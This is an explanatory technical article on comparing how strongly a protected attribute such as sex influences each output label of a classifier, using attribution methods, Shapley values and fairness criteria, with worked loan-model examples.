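# Comparing how strongly a protected attribute influences different model outputs as a test of fairness

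## Protected attributes, output labels and measures of influence

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. A lender might use one to sort loan applications into three: approve, refer to a loan officer, or decline. If the applicant's sex is one of the inputs, an auditor can check the model for unfairness by measuring how much sex changes the score for each category and comparing the results. If being a woman lowers the score for approval and raises the score for decline, sex counts against women in this model. If it moves all three scores by about the same amount, it has little effect on which score is highest.

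A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or age, on which decisions should not depend. In this example it is sex, written as A in the formulas below. The output labels are approve, refer and decline. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to one output, according to a stated method. The cross-label gap is the protected attribute's attribution to one label minus its attribution to another.

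With only two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other, so there is little to compare. With a third label, a protected attribute can affect some labels and not others. For example, a model might refer some women it would have approved if they were men, but decline women at the same rate as before. An auditor who looked only at declines would miss this effect.

### Logits and probabilities

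A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. Take an invented loan model with two inputs: income m, counted in standard deviations above the average, and sex, with A = 1 for a woman and A = 0 for a man. Its logits are

- approve: 2m − A·m²
- refer: 0
- decline: −m + A/2

All the examples here use incomes between the average (m = 0) and one standard deviation above it (m = 1). In this range, a higher income raises the approve logit, but by less for a woman than for a man. At m = 1, the three logits are 1, 0 and −0.5 for a woman and 2, 0 and −1 for a man.

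Logits have no natural unit, so most classifiers convert them into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all labels. The woman's probabilities are 62.9% for approve, 23.1% for refer and 14.0% for decline; the man's are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Her chance of referral is about twice his, although sex does not appear in the refer logit. Softmax probabilities must add up to one, so when sex lowers the probability of approval, the combined probability of the other labels must rise by the same amount.

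Some models instead give each label its own yes/no score by passing its logit z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which returns a number between 0 and 1. Google's developer pages on multi-class classification note that these scores need not sum to one. In the loan example, the woman's scores would be 0.73, 0.50 and 0.38, and the man's 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. The referral score is now the same for both because each score depends only on its own label's logit.

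An auditor has to decide whether to measure influence on logits or on probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to generate images that an image classifier would score highly for a given class, because a search that maximises a softmax probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. Much of the later literature also uses logits. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines the thing to explain in a multi-class model as the logit of one target class. The calculations below also use logits.

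### Three ways to compute an attribution

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes as one input changes and the others stay put:

gradient = ∂zₖ/∂A, evaluated at the applicant's own inputs

For the approve logit this is −m², so for the woman with m = 1 it is −1. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, describe the gradient as the limit of an experiment that changes one input slightly and measures the effect on one particular output. This experiment is slightly odd for an input that takes only the values 0 and 1, but the gradient takes little computation and fairness researchers adopted it early. *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (2020) uses its absolute value as a fairness measure called prediction sensitivity, on the hypothesis that predictions which rely heavily on the protected attribute will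 tend to disadvantage the protected group.

Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, extended the idea to many labels. They fill a table with the absolute gradient of every label's probability with respect to every input, keep the columns that carry protected information, and take a weighted average over the labels. In their experiments every label gets equal weight. A single number per prediction is convenient, but it hides the differences between labels that a cross-label comparison needs. For example, the gradients of the three loan logits with respect to sex are −1, 0 and +1/2. Averaging their absolute values gives 1/2, which doesn't show that sex pushes approval down and decline up.

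The gradient has a more basic weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input receives no credit, even though moving it up from 0 produced the whole change. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a comparison point x′ to the actual input x:

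integrated gradient = (A − A′) × ∫₀¹ ∂zₖ/∂A (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Integrated gradients measures contributions relative to a reference input, called the comparison point, and the choice of this point matters a good deal. Here it is a man with average income (m = 0, A = 0). Along the line to the woman with m = 1, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient with respect to sex at each step is −α², and the attribution of sex to approve is −∫₀¹ α² dα = −1/3. This is smaller in magnitude than the gradient at the woman's input because the line starts at average income, where sex has no effect on the approve logit. The method satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions of all inputs sum to the difference between the output at the input x and the output at the comparison point x′. Here the attributions are 4/3 for income and −1/3 for sex, and their sum, 1, equals the difference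 between the two approve logits.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. As an attribution it treats the inputs as the players. Start from the comparison point, switch the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how much the logit moves when sex has its turn; then average over all possible orders. For d inputs the formula is

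Shapley value = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the logit when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have those of the comparison point. Two inputs allow only two orders. If sex switches first, at average income, the approve logit does not move. If it switches after income, the logit falls from 2 to 1. The average is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −1/2.

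The table shows all three methods applied to the same woman and the same model, with the same comparison point for the two methods that need one.

| Method | Approve | Refer | Decline | Cross-label gap (approve minus decline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | +1/2 | −3/2 |
| Integrated gradients | −1/3 | 0 | +1/2 | −5/6 |
| Shapley value | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 | −1 |

The gap has the same sign in every row, but the largest is nearly twice the smallest. With a tolerance of 0.9, the model would pass under integrated gradients and fail under the other two methods. All three figures are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients, their own method, with the Shapley approach on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Integrated gradients gave all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley approach split it evenly, and they call a preference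 for either result "somewhat subjective". Attribution methods also commonly disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A cross-label gap therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the attribution method.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. An exact Shapley value requires an evaluation for every subset of inputs, which Sarpong and Commey regard as generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so software estimates it from a random sample of input orderings.

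### Quantitative Input Influence

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) is an early example of using the Shapley value to look for discrimination. Its method, QII, starts with a quantity of interest, such as the share of women a model accepts. The analyst replaces one input, such as gender, with a value drawn at random from the population, keeps the other inputs unchanged, and measures the quantity again. The influence of gender is the original figure minus the new one.

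An input's influence can be measured by replacing its values with random ones and observing how the output changes. One example is a moving company that uses a classifier to help it hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they are correlated. The classifier accepts 20% of women. Randomizing gender leaves that share unchanged, while randomizing lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. An analyst could not tell from the correlation between gender and hiring alone which of the two inputs the classifier was using. The distinction matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

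But changing one input at a time often has no effect. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts only people who are both old and well paid, so a young applicant with a low income is still rejected if the analyst changes only age or only income. On a standard income dataset, they found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input influenced the outcome. They therefore change inputs in sets and use the Shapley value to average the influence each input adds to the sets it joins.

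The quantity of interest can be the probability of any output, for one person or for a group. An auditor of the loan model could run the calculation once for each of the three labels and compare the results. The Shapley value remains a standard tool for this. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) adapts it so that the players can be the levels of a sensitive feature as well as the features.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

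Most fairness tests compare how often groups receive each output, not how strongly the protected attribute influences it. Demographic parity requires that each group receive a given output at the same rate. Equalized odds requires the same rate among people with the same true outcome. For a loan, men and women who would repay must be approved at the same rate, and so must men and women who would default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity. Both criteria extend to more than two labels, and *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) states each as a condition on every possible prediction.

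Here is an invented set of decisions on 100 men and 100 women.

| Group | True outcome | Approve | Refer | Decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | would repay | 60 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Men | would default | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Women | would repay | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Women | would default | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Equalized odds holds for all three labels. The lender approves 75% of the people who would repay and 25% of those who would default, whatever their sex. Within each of these two groups, the refer and decline rates are also the same for men and women. Demographic parity fails because the lender approves 65 men and 55 women.

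The lender could achieve parity by approving any ten more women. Suppose it picks ten who would default, eight from the declined and two from the referred. Every label now has the same total for men and women, but the approval rate among defaulters is 50% for women and 25% for men, so equalized odds fails. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a decision-maker accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other as long as the percentages agree. They add that parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. In the table, such a predictor would approve 80 men and 60 women.

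Hardt and colleagues call both criteria "oblivious" because an auditor can verify them from the predictions, the true outcomes and group membership alone, without knowing which inputs the model has or how it combines them. The table of loan decisions, for example, does not show whether sex was among the model's inputs. Attributions measure how much each input contributes to the model's output, so computing them requires access to the model, or at least the ability to query it.

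### What to hold fixed

A cross-label gap compares a protected attribute's influence on different labels for the same person, such as how far sex pushes an applicant towards "approve" and how far it pushes them towards "decline". What follows is mainly about this comparison. Two other comparisons use the same attributions and are easily confused with it.

One of them sorts people by label. An auditor might average the attribution of sex to approve among applicants whom the model approves, do the same among those whom it declines, and subtract one average from the other. In the invented loan model, a woman with m = 1 has approve as her most probable label, and integrated gradients give sex an attribution of −1/3 to that label. A woman with average income has decline as her most probable label, and her attribution of sex to approve is 0. But sex adds 1/2 to her decline logit, and without that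 her three logits would be equal. The sorted comparison misses this harm because it uses only one label, and because the women it compares differ in income. Sorting by the true outcome instead of the predicted one has the same two problems.

Some influence measures are defined relative to the label a person received. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017), a positive value means that increasing the feature makes that same label more likely. Averaging this measure over approved and declined applicants would therefore mix influence on approval with influence on decline.

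The other comparison fixes the label and varies the demographic group, often to compare the influence of inputs other than the protected attribute. In the loan model, with the average-income man still as the comparison point, integrated gradients attribute 2 points on the approve logit to an income of m = 1 for a man and 4/3 points for a woman. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey a family of measures built on such differences. In their opening example, two applicants who differ only in their group both get the loan, but the model weights debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

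*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) examines 960 models that classify skin lesions or detect glaucoma from images. Among patients with the same true diagnosis, it compares each demographic group's average score with the overall average. When a model's last step is linear, the gap in scores equals the sum of the signed gaps in the contributions of its internal features, so large gaps in opposite directions can add up to almost nothing. In models trained to even out only scores or error rates, between 63% and 83% of the total difference in contributions cancelled in this way. Similar average scores for two groups are therefore weak evidence that a model reaches those scores in the same way for both. The study compares only one output score between groups, so it does not measure whether race or gender pushes a patient more strongly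 towards one diagnosis than another.

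## The arithmetic of comparing influence across outputs

Because softmax probabilities add up to one, the attributions of sex to the different labels' probabilities depend on one another. Logits don't have this constraint, but a developer can change every logit in a model without changing any of its probabilities.

### Attributions to probabilities sum to zero

Write φ(pₖ) for the attribution of the protected attribute A to the probability of label k. If the attribution is a Shapley value, its sum over all labels is

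Σₖ φ(pₖ) = φ(Σₖ pₖ) = φ(1) = 0

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) lists the axioms that define the Shapley value, and the derivation needs two of them. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions, so the sum can move inside φ. The probabilities add up to 1, so the function inside φ is a constant. The dummy axiom gives zero attribution to any input that never changes the output, so A's attribution for this constant is zero. Gradients and integrated gradients give the same result because the gradient of a constant is zero.

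In the loan model, the gradients of the woman's three probabilities with respect to sex are −0.28 for approve, +0.13 for refer and +0.15 for decline, which sum to zero. The same is true of a model fitted to real data. Rodríguez's *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients* uses 1987 data on young men to predict whether each was in school, at home or working from his race, education and work experience. On average, being black changes these three probabilities by −1.8, +5.9 and −4.1 percentage points.

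A feature's attributions across the labels sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one, not because the attribution method links the labels. In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that any method that satisfies the Shapley axioms for a model with several outputs must compute the attributions to each output separately.

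If A has the same attribution to all K labels, that attribution must be zero, because the attributions sum to zero. An auditor can conclude this only by comparing all the labels. Suppose a lender's model refers more women to a loan officer and approves and declines equally fewer, so that the attributions of sex are −0.1 to approve, +0.2 to refer and −0.1 to decline. The gap between approve and decline is zero, although sex has a large effect on referrals. With K labels, an auditor has to check K − 1 gaps, such as those between approve and each of the other labels.

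With only two labels, the attributions are equal and opposite: φ(approve) = −φ(decline). The difference between their absolute sizes is therefore zero for every two-label model, including one that approves all men and declines all women. The signed gap, φ(approve) − φ(decline) = 2φ(approve), does detect influence, but a tolerance of 0.1 on the gap is a tolerance of 0.05 on the change in probability. Absolute sizes can also mislead when there are three labels. If the attributions are −0.2, 0 and +0.2, the first and last have the same absolute size, although A lowers the probability of one label and raises that of the other.

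### Why a single logit is uninformative

Adding the same amount t to every logit leaves every softmax probability unchanged, because the factor exp(t) cancels:

exp(zₖ + t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + t) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The amount t can depend on the inputs, including the protected attribute. Suppose the developer of the loan model adds A·m² to all three logits. They become

- approve: 2m
- refer: A·m²
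- decline: −m + A/2 + A·m²

Every applicant has the same probabilities as before. But the approve logit no longer depends on sex, so all three attribution methods give sex a score of zero there. An auditor who looked only at this logit would conclude that sex has no effect on approval, even though a woman with m = 1 is still about 21 percentage points less likely to be approved than a man with the same income.

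Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activity of the network's units for the top left corner of the image, multiplied it by ten and added the result to every logit. Heatmaps based on logits then highlighted the corner instead of the football or dog they should have highlighted. The classifier's probabilities stayed the same, and so did heatmaps based on them. Further training would not remove the addition, because the addition does not affect the training loss.

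This problem can arise unintentionally. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs may produce models with the same probabilities near a given input but very different logit gradients.

### The gap in logits and the log-odds

The cross-label gap does not have this problem because t appears in both logits and cancels when the auditor subtracts them. In the altered loan model, the gradients with respect to sex at m = 1 are 0 for approve, 1 for refer and 3/2 for decline. The gap between approve and decline is still −3/2.

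What the gap measures follows from the softmax formula. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of their labels:

zᵢ − zⱼ = log(pᵢ / pⱼ)

By linearity, the gap φ(zᵢ) − φ(zⱼ) is A's attribution for these log-odds. Chen and Guo use the same step for the difference between two class probabilities. In the loan model, the Shapley gap between approve and decline is −1, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of approval against decline by e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

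An auditor who wants one number per label can subtract the average over all labels from each logit attribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on an attribution method called DeepLIFT, applies this correction to a network's weights and notes that an input with the same weight on every logit has no effect on the softmax output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, apply it to the contributions instead. For the loan model's gradients, the corrected values are −5/6, +1/6 and +2/3, whether or not the developer has added A·m².

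Statisticians deal with the same ambiguity by setting one label's logit to zero and calling that label the baseline. Paolino (2020), in *Predicted Probabilities and Inference with Multinomial Logit*, warns that the coefficients then depend on the choice of baseline. In Rodríguez's model, with school as the baseline, the coefficient of being black is 0.311 for work and 0.813 for home. With home as the baseline, the model would make the same predictions, but the coefficient for work would change sign, to 0.311 − 0.813 = −0.502.

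The log-odds of two labels do not show whether the probability of either one rises. The coefficient of 0.311 means that, compared with other men of the same education and experience, black men have 37% higher odds of working rather than being in school. Yet their probability of working is about four points lower. The reason is that the odds of being at home rather than in school more than double, which takes probability from both other labels. For a small change in A, the effect on a label's probability is

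∂pₖ/∂A = pₖ × (gₖ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ)

where gₖ is the gradient of label k's logit. A label gains probability only if its own gradient is larger than the average gradient, weighted by the labels' probabilities. At the average predicted probabilities for non-black men, this weighted average is about 0.375, which is more than 0.311, so the probability of working falls.

### A worked example with three labels

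In this example, a model's three logits are equal when A = 0, so each label has a probability of one third. The table shows what happens when changing A to 1 adds different amounts to the logits.

| Amounts A adds to the logits | Probability of label 1 | Probability of label 2 | Probability of label 3 | Gap in logits (label 1 minus label 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
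| 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1 |

In the second row, A adds nothing to the logit of label 2, but that label's probability still falls by 2.6 percentage points. The exponentials of the three logits are 1.649, 1 and 0.607. Label 1's exponential rises by more than label 3's falls, so the total rises from 3 to 3.255 and label 2's share shrinks. An auditor who looked only at label 2's logit would miss this change.

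A gradient computed at A = 0 would not show it either, because the weighted average of the three logit gradients is exactly zero at that point. The formula therefore predicts no change for label 2. It predicts a loss only once A rises above 0 and label 1 gains weight in the average.

Among the rows with equal amounts, the third has the largest attributions to individual logits, but A has no effect on any probability in that row. Adding 2 to each logit in the second row gives the fourth row, which has the same probabilities and the same gap.

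### Equal attributions at every input

If A adds the same amount to every logit at every input, changing A while keeping the other inputs fixed does not change the probabilities, so A has no direct influence on them. Other features that carry information about A may still affect the probabilities.

Equal attributions at one input are much weaker evidence. Suppose that being a woman raises the log-odds of approval against decline by 1 at the comparison point's income and lowers them by 1 at the applicant's own income. The Shapley value for sex is the average of these two effects, which is zero, even though the applicant has lower odds of approval than a man with her income.

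A feature can influence a model's output even if its attribution is zero for everyone in a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example for SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value that takes a whole population as its comparison point. The example has a function of two features and a dataset whose points all lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP combines features from different data points, so it evaluates the function at points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the outputs there so that the effects cancelled.

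To prove from SHAP values that a function does not depend on the protected attribute A, an auditor must compute them for every combination of the feature values in the data, including combinations that do not occur there. If the SHAP value for A is zero at all of these points, the function does not depend on A at any of them. The auditor can approximate this test by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. For a softmax model, the functions to test are the log-odds of each other label against one chosen label.

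### Separate yes/no outputs

When a model gives each label a separate sigmoid score, the scores don't have to sum to one. Suppose a bank uses such a model to decide whether to offer a customer a credit card, an overdraft and a mortgage, and all three logits are zero for a man. Each score is then 0.5. If being a woman subtracts 2 from every logit, each score drops to about 0.12. The cross-label gaps in attribution are all zero, but women are worse off on every product. A training constraint that equalizes attribution across labels would leave this harm in place, so the auditor has to check each attribution as well as the gaps.

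The size of an effect on a sigmoid score also depends on the score's starting value. The gradient of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero near 0 and 1, where the score is saturated. A small change in the logit therefore changes the probability by approximately

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × Δz

If the protected attribute A adds 0.5 to the logit of each of two labels, a probability of 0.5 rises by about 0.122 and a probability of 0.02 rises by about 0.013. The increases differ because a probability p changes with its logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0196 at p = 0.02. An auditor would find a gap of about 0.11 between the two labels on the probability scale and no gap on the logit scale.

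Neither scale is right for every purpose. If the second label is a fraud warning, a rise in its probability from 0.020 to 0.033 makes warnings 63% more likely for people in that position, but the absolute change is small and easy to overlook. A large logit effect can also have few practical consequences. If sex lowers an approval logit from 6 to 4, the odds of approval fall by a factor of about seven, but the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982.

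Softmax probabilities also saturate, because their gradient contains the factor pₖ. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits for this reason, whereas Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish near saturation. For a fairness audit of a softmax model, it makes sense to report both the gap in logits and the change in each probability, because the gap does not depend on arbitrary shifts and the probabilities show how much the attribute matters for the people concerned.

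### Averages over a population

So far each attribution has concerned one person, but an audit usually covers thousands. The average attribution is the most obvious way to summarize them, but it can be zero no matter how strongly the model uses the protected attribute.

Take a linear logit in which A has weight w. With the population as the comparison point, the SHAP value of A for one person is

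φ(A) = w × (A − Ā)

where Ā is the population average of A. The average of A − Ā over the population is zero, so the average attribution is zero too, whatever the weight. For example, suppose 40% of applicants are women and sex has a weight of −1 in the approve logit and +1 in the decline logit.

| Summary of the SHAP values of sex | Approve | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Average for women | −0.6 | +0.6 |
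| Average for men | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Women's average minus men's | −1 | +1 |

The average over everyone would also be zero if the weights were −10 and +10. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, derive a matching formula for the weighted naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a log-odds term for each input. An input's Shapley value is its log-odds term minus the population average of that term, so the signed values again average to zero.

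Averaging the absolute values prevents this cancellation. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes the mean absolute SHAP value of the protected attribute as a check for demographic parity, where a value well above zero suggests a violation. But this average has no sign, so approve and decline look alike in the table, although sex counts against women on both. It also depends on group sizes. In a linear model where a share q of the population has A = 1, it equals 2q(1 − q)|w|. With a weight of 1, this is 0.5 for groups of equal size but only 0.095 if one group is 5% of the population. A fixed tolerance would therefore allow a much larger weight against a small minority.

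The difference between the two groups' averages equals the weight, including its sign, regardless of group size. *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) compares SHAP values between privileged and unprivileged groups in this way, and the SHAP software can plot the comparison. According to the SHAP guide *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, the differences for all features add up to the difference between the groups' average model outputs.

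Group averages can still hide effects that vary within a group. If sex adds 0.5 to the approve logit for half of the women and subtracts 0.5 for the other half, the average effect for women is zero, but the average absolute effect is 0.5. An auditor needs both figures for each label, and preferably the full distribution of attributions.

Summing absolute values across labels, as Krishna and colleagues do in their weighted average, loses the direction of influence. Lemaire and Clérot avoid this by keeping a separate signed value for each class.

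### Shapley compositions

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, propose describing an input's influence on all labels at once. They object to explaining each label separately because the relative sizes of the probabilities are what matter. Their attribution for each input is called a Shapley composition. Like the probabilities, it is a set of positive numbers, one per label, that add up to one.

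Instead of adding two compositions, the analyst multiplies them label by label and rescales the result to sum to one. Instead of multiplying a composition by a number, the analyst raises each part to that power and rescales. The usual Shapley procedure, carried out with these two operations, gives the composition for an input. If all its parts are equal, the input has no influence.

For the woman with m = 1 in the loan model, the Shapley values of sex for the three logits were −1/2, 0 and +1/2. Applying softmax to them gives the composition of sex:

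- sex: 0.186 approve, 0.307 refer, 0.506 decline
- income: 0.766 approve, 0.171 refer, 0.063 decline

The comparison point, a man with average income, has a probability of one third for each label. Multiplying these probabilities by both compositions and rescaling gives the woman's actual probabilities of 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%.

This is an instance of efficiency, one of three axioms that Shapley compositions satisfy, which corresponds to completeness in integrated gradients. Symmetry requires that two inputs have the same composition if adding either one to any set of other inputs has the same effect. Linearity requires that if a model combines two others by the operations above, its compositions combine theirs in the same way. Noé and colleagues prove that no other attribution satisfies all three axioms.

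This does not conflict with Biccari and colleagues' theorem that the Shapley axioms require a separate calculation for each output, because the theorem uses ordinary addition and Noé and colleagues apply the axioms with a different kind. Once the compositions are written as log-ratios, the calculation is again an ordinary Shapley calculation for each coordinate.

The norm of an input's composition measures the overall strength of the input's influence. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the logarithm of each part and the average of those logarithms. In the loan example, the norm is 0.71 for sex and 1.78 for income. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change it. Because the norm has no direction, Noé and colleagues also project the composition onto each label to show whether the input favours that label relative to the others.

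One example from Noé and colleagues is a classifier that assigns iris flowers to three species from four measurements. For one *versicolor* flower, the norms were 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The two petal measurements pushed the prediction in almost the same direction, towards *versicolor*. The projection of petal length onto a second species, *virginica*, was only 0.01, which they take to mean that petal length hardly affected that species' probability.

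A label's projection is proportional to its logit attribution minus the average over labels, and a label with a projection of zero can still lose probability. In the worked example, label 2 has a projection of exactly zero, but its probability falls from 0.333 to 0.307. Someone using compositions to look for discrimination should therefore check the probabilities too.

The evidence for the method is limited to small demonstrations on flowers and handwritten digits, none of which concern fairness. With more than four labels, the compositions no longer fit in a single three-dimensional plot, although bar charts still work. The amount of computation grows with the number of features, as it does for ordinary Shapley values. The estimation algorithm also assumes that the features are independent, which is rarely true of loan applications because income, occupation and sex are usually correlated.

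## How the comparison point and correlated features change the result

The loan example used a man with average income as the comparison point. The table shows how the Shapley values of sex for the same woman, with m = 1, change when the auditor picks a different comparison point.

| Comparison point | Approve | Decline | Cross-label gap (approve minus decline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with average income (m = 0) | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1 |
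| Man with the woman's income (m = 1) | −1 | +1/2 | −3/2 |
| Woman with average income (m = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap in the last row is zero because both people are women, so sex doesn't change. It would be zero for any model, however biased. An auditor can make this comparison by accident. Sarpong and Commey list an input of all zeros among the common comparison points. If the lender's data code women as 0 and men as 1, that input represents a woman, and sex gets an attribution of zero for every female applicant. The population mean is another common choice. If 40% of applicants are women, the mean for sex is 0.6 under the same coding, a value that no applicant has.

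The comparison point can also be a group of people, and the attribution is then the average over its members. The model is the same, but with a group of half men and half women, all with average income, the gap is −1/2, which is half the gap for men alone. The most direct way to find out whether sex counts against this particular woman is to compare her with a man who has the same income, because the two differ only in sex.

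### Two rules for absent features

An auditor who uses a whole population as the comparison point also needs a rule for filling in absent features. Suppose the calculation fixes an applicant's age but not her years of work experience. The auditor could draw a value for her experience from all applicants or only from those her age.

The interventional rule draws the absent features from the whole population and ignores the features already fixed:

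v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The conditional rule draws them from people who share the fixed values:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model's output, S is the set of fixed features, x_S contains the applicant's values for those features, and X_R contains random values for the rest. Either version of v(S) can be used in the same Shapley formula. In general, the two rules agree only when the features are independent. Datta and colleagues' QII uses the interventional rule. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that the SHAP software also uses it by default, and they note that the conditional expectation is hard to estimate.

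Suppose a model has two inputs, work experience x₁ and age A, but outputs x₁ and ignores A. Both inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a person with A = 1, the expected value of x₁ is then 0.8.

| Features fixed | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
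| both | x₁ | x₁ |

Under the interventional rule, fixing age (A) never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. Under the conditional rule, fixing A before x₁ raises the expected output by 0.8 and fixing it after x₁ changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. If x₁ is the approve logit and −x₁ is the decline logit, the cross-label gap for A is 0 under the interventional rule and 0.8 under the conditional rule.

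The conditional rule can also give a value of zero to a feature that the model uses. If the output is instead x₁ − (2/3)A, then for a person with x₁ = 1 and A = 1, fixing A first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.13, because the experience that usually comes with age outweighs the penalty. Fixing A after x₁ lowers the expected output from 0.47 to 0.33. The two effects cancel, so the conditional value of age is 0, while the interventional value is −2/3.

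A conditional Shapley value of zero also doesn't prove that outputs are independent of the protected attribute. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected attribute is its square, and the model uses only x₁. The positive and negative values of x₁ average to zero at each value of the attribute, so the attribute's conditional Shapley value is zero for everyone. But people with an attribute of 4 get more extreme outputs than people with an attribute of 1.

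### Fidelity to the model or to the data

People who favor the interventional rule argue that an explanation of a model should depend only on what the model does. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature means drawing its value without regard to the other features. They think the original theory behind SHAP was wrong to prefer conditional expectations, and that the software was right to use interventional ones, although it did so only as an approximation. The intervention changes the model's inputs but nothing about the person.

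*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same case with two binary features. The model outputs the first feature, and the second matches it with probability p. The second feature's interventional value is zero, but for a person who has both features, its conditional value is (p − 0.5)/2, which is 0.2 when p = 0.9. If the second feature were sex, an auditor could mistake the conditional value for evidence that the model uses sex.

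The case for the conditional rule is that real-world features do not vary independently, and analysts sometimes want to know how they are related. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the purpose, and they tested each rule on a task.

One experiment tested fidelity to the model using a logistic regression trained to predict default from LendingClub loan data. It ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features that had little or no weight in the model.

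To test fidelity to the data, the researchers took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of those 40 genes. The model was a sparse regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and ignore the others, so a biologist looking for candidate genes would want the credit spread more widely.

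The conditional rule may also be useful in fairness work. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it still received conditional importance because it is correlated with features that were. An auditor could use the rule in the same way to look for links between the features in a lender's model and a protected attribute the lender left out, although Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such links.

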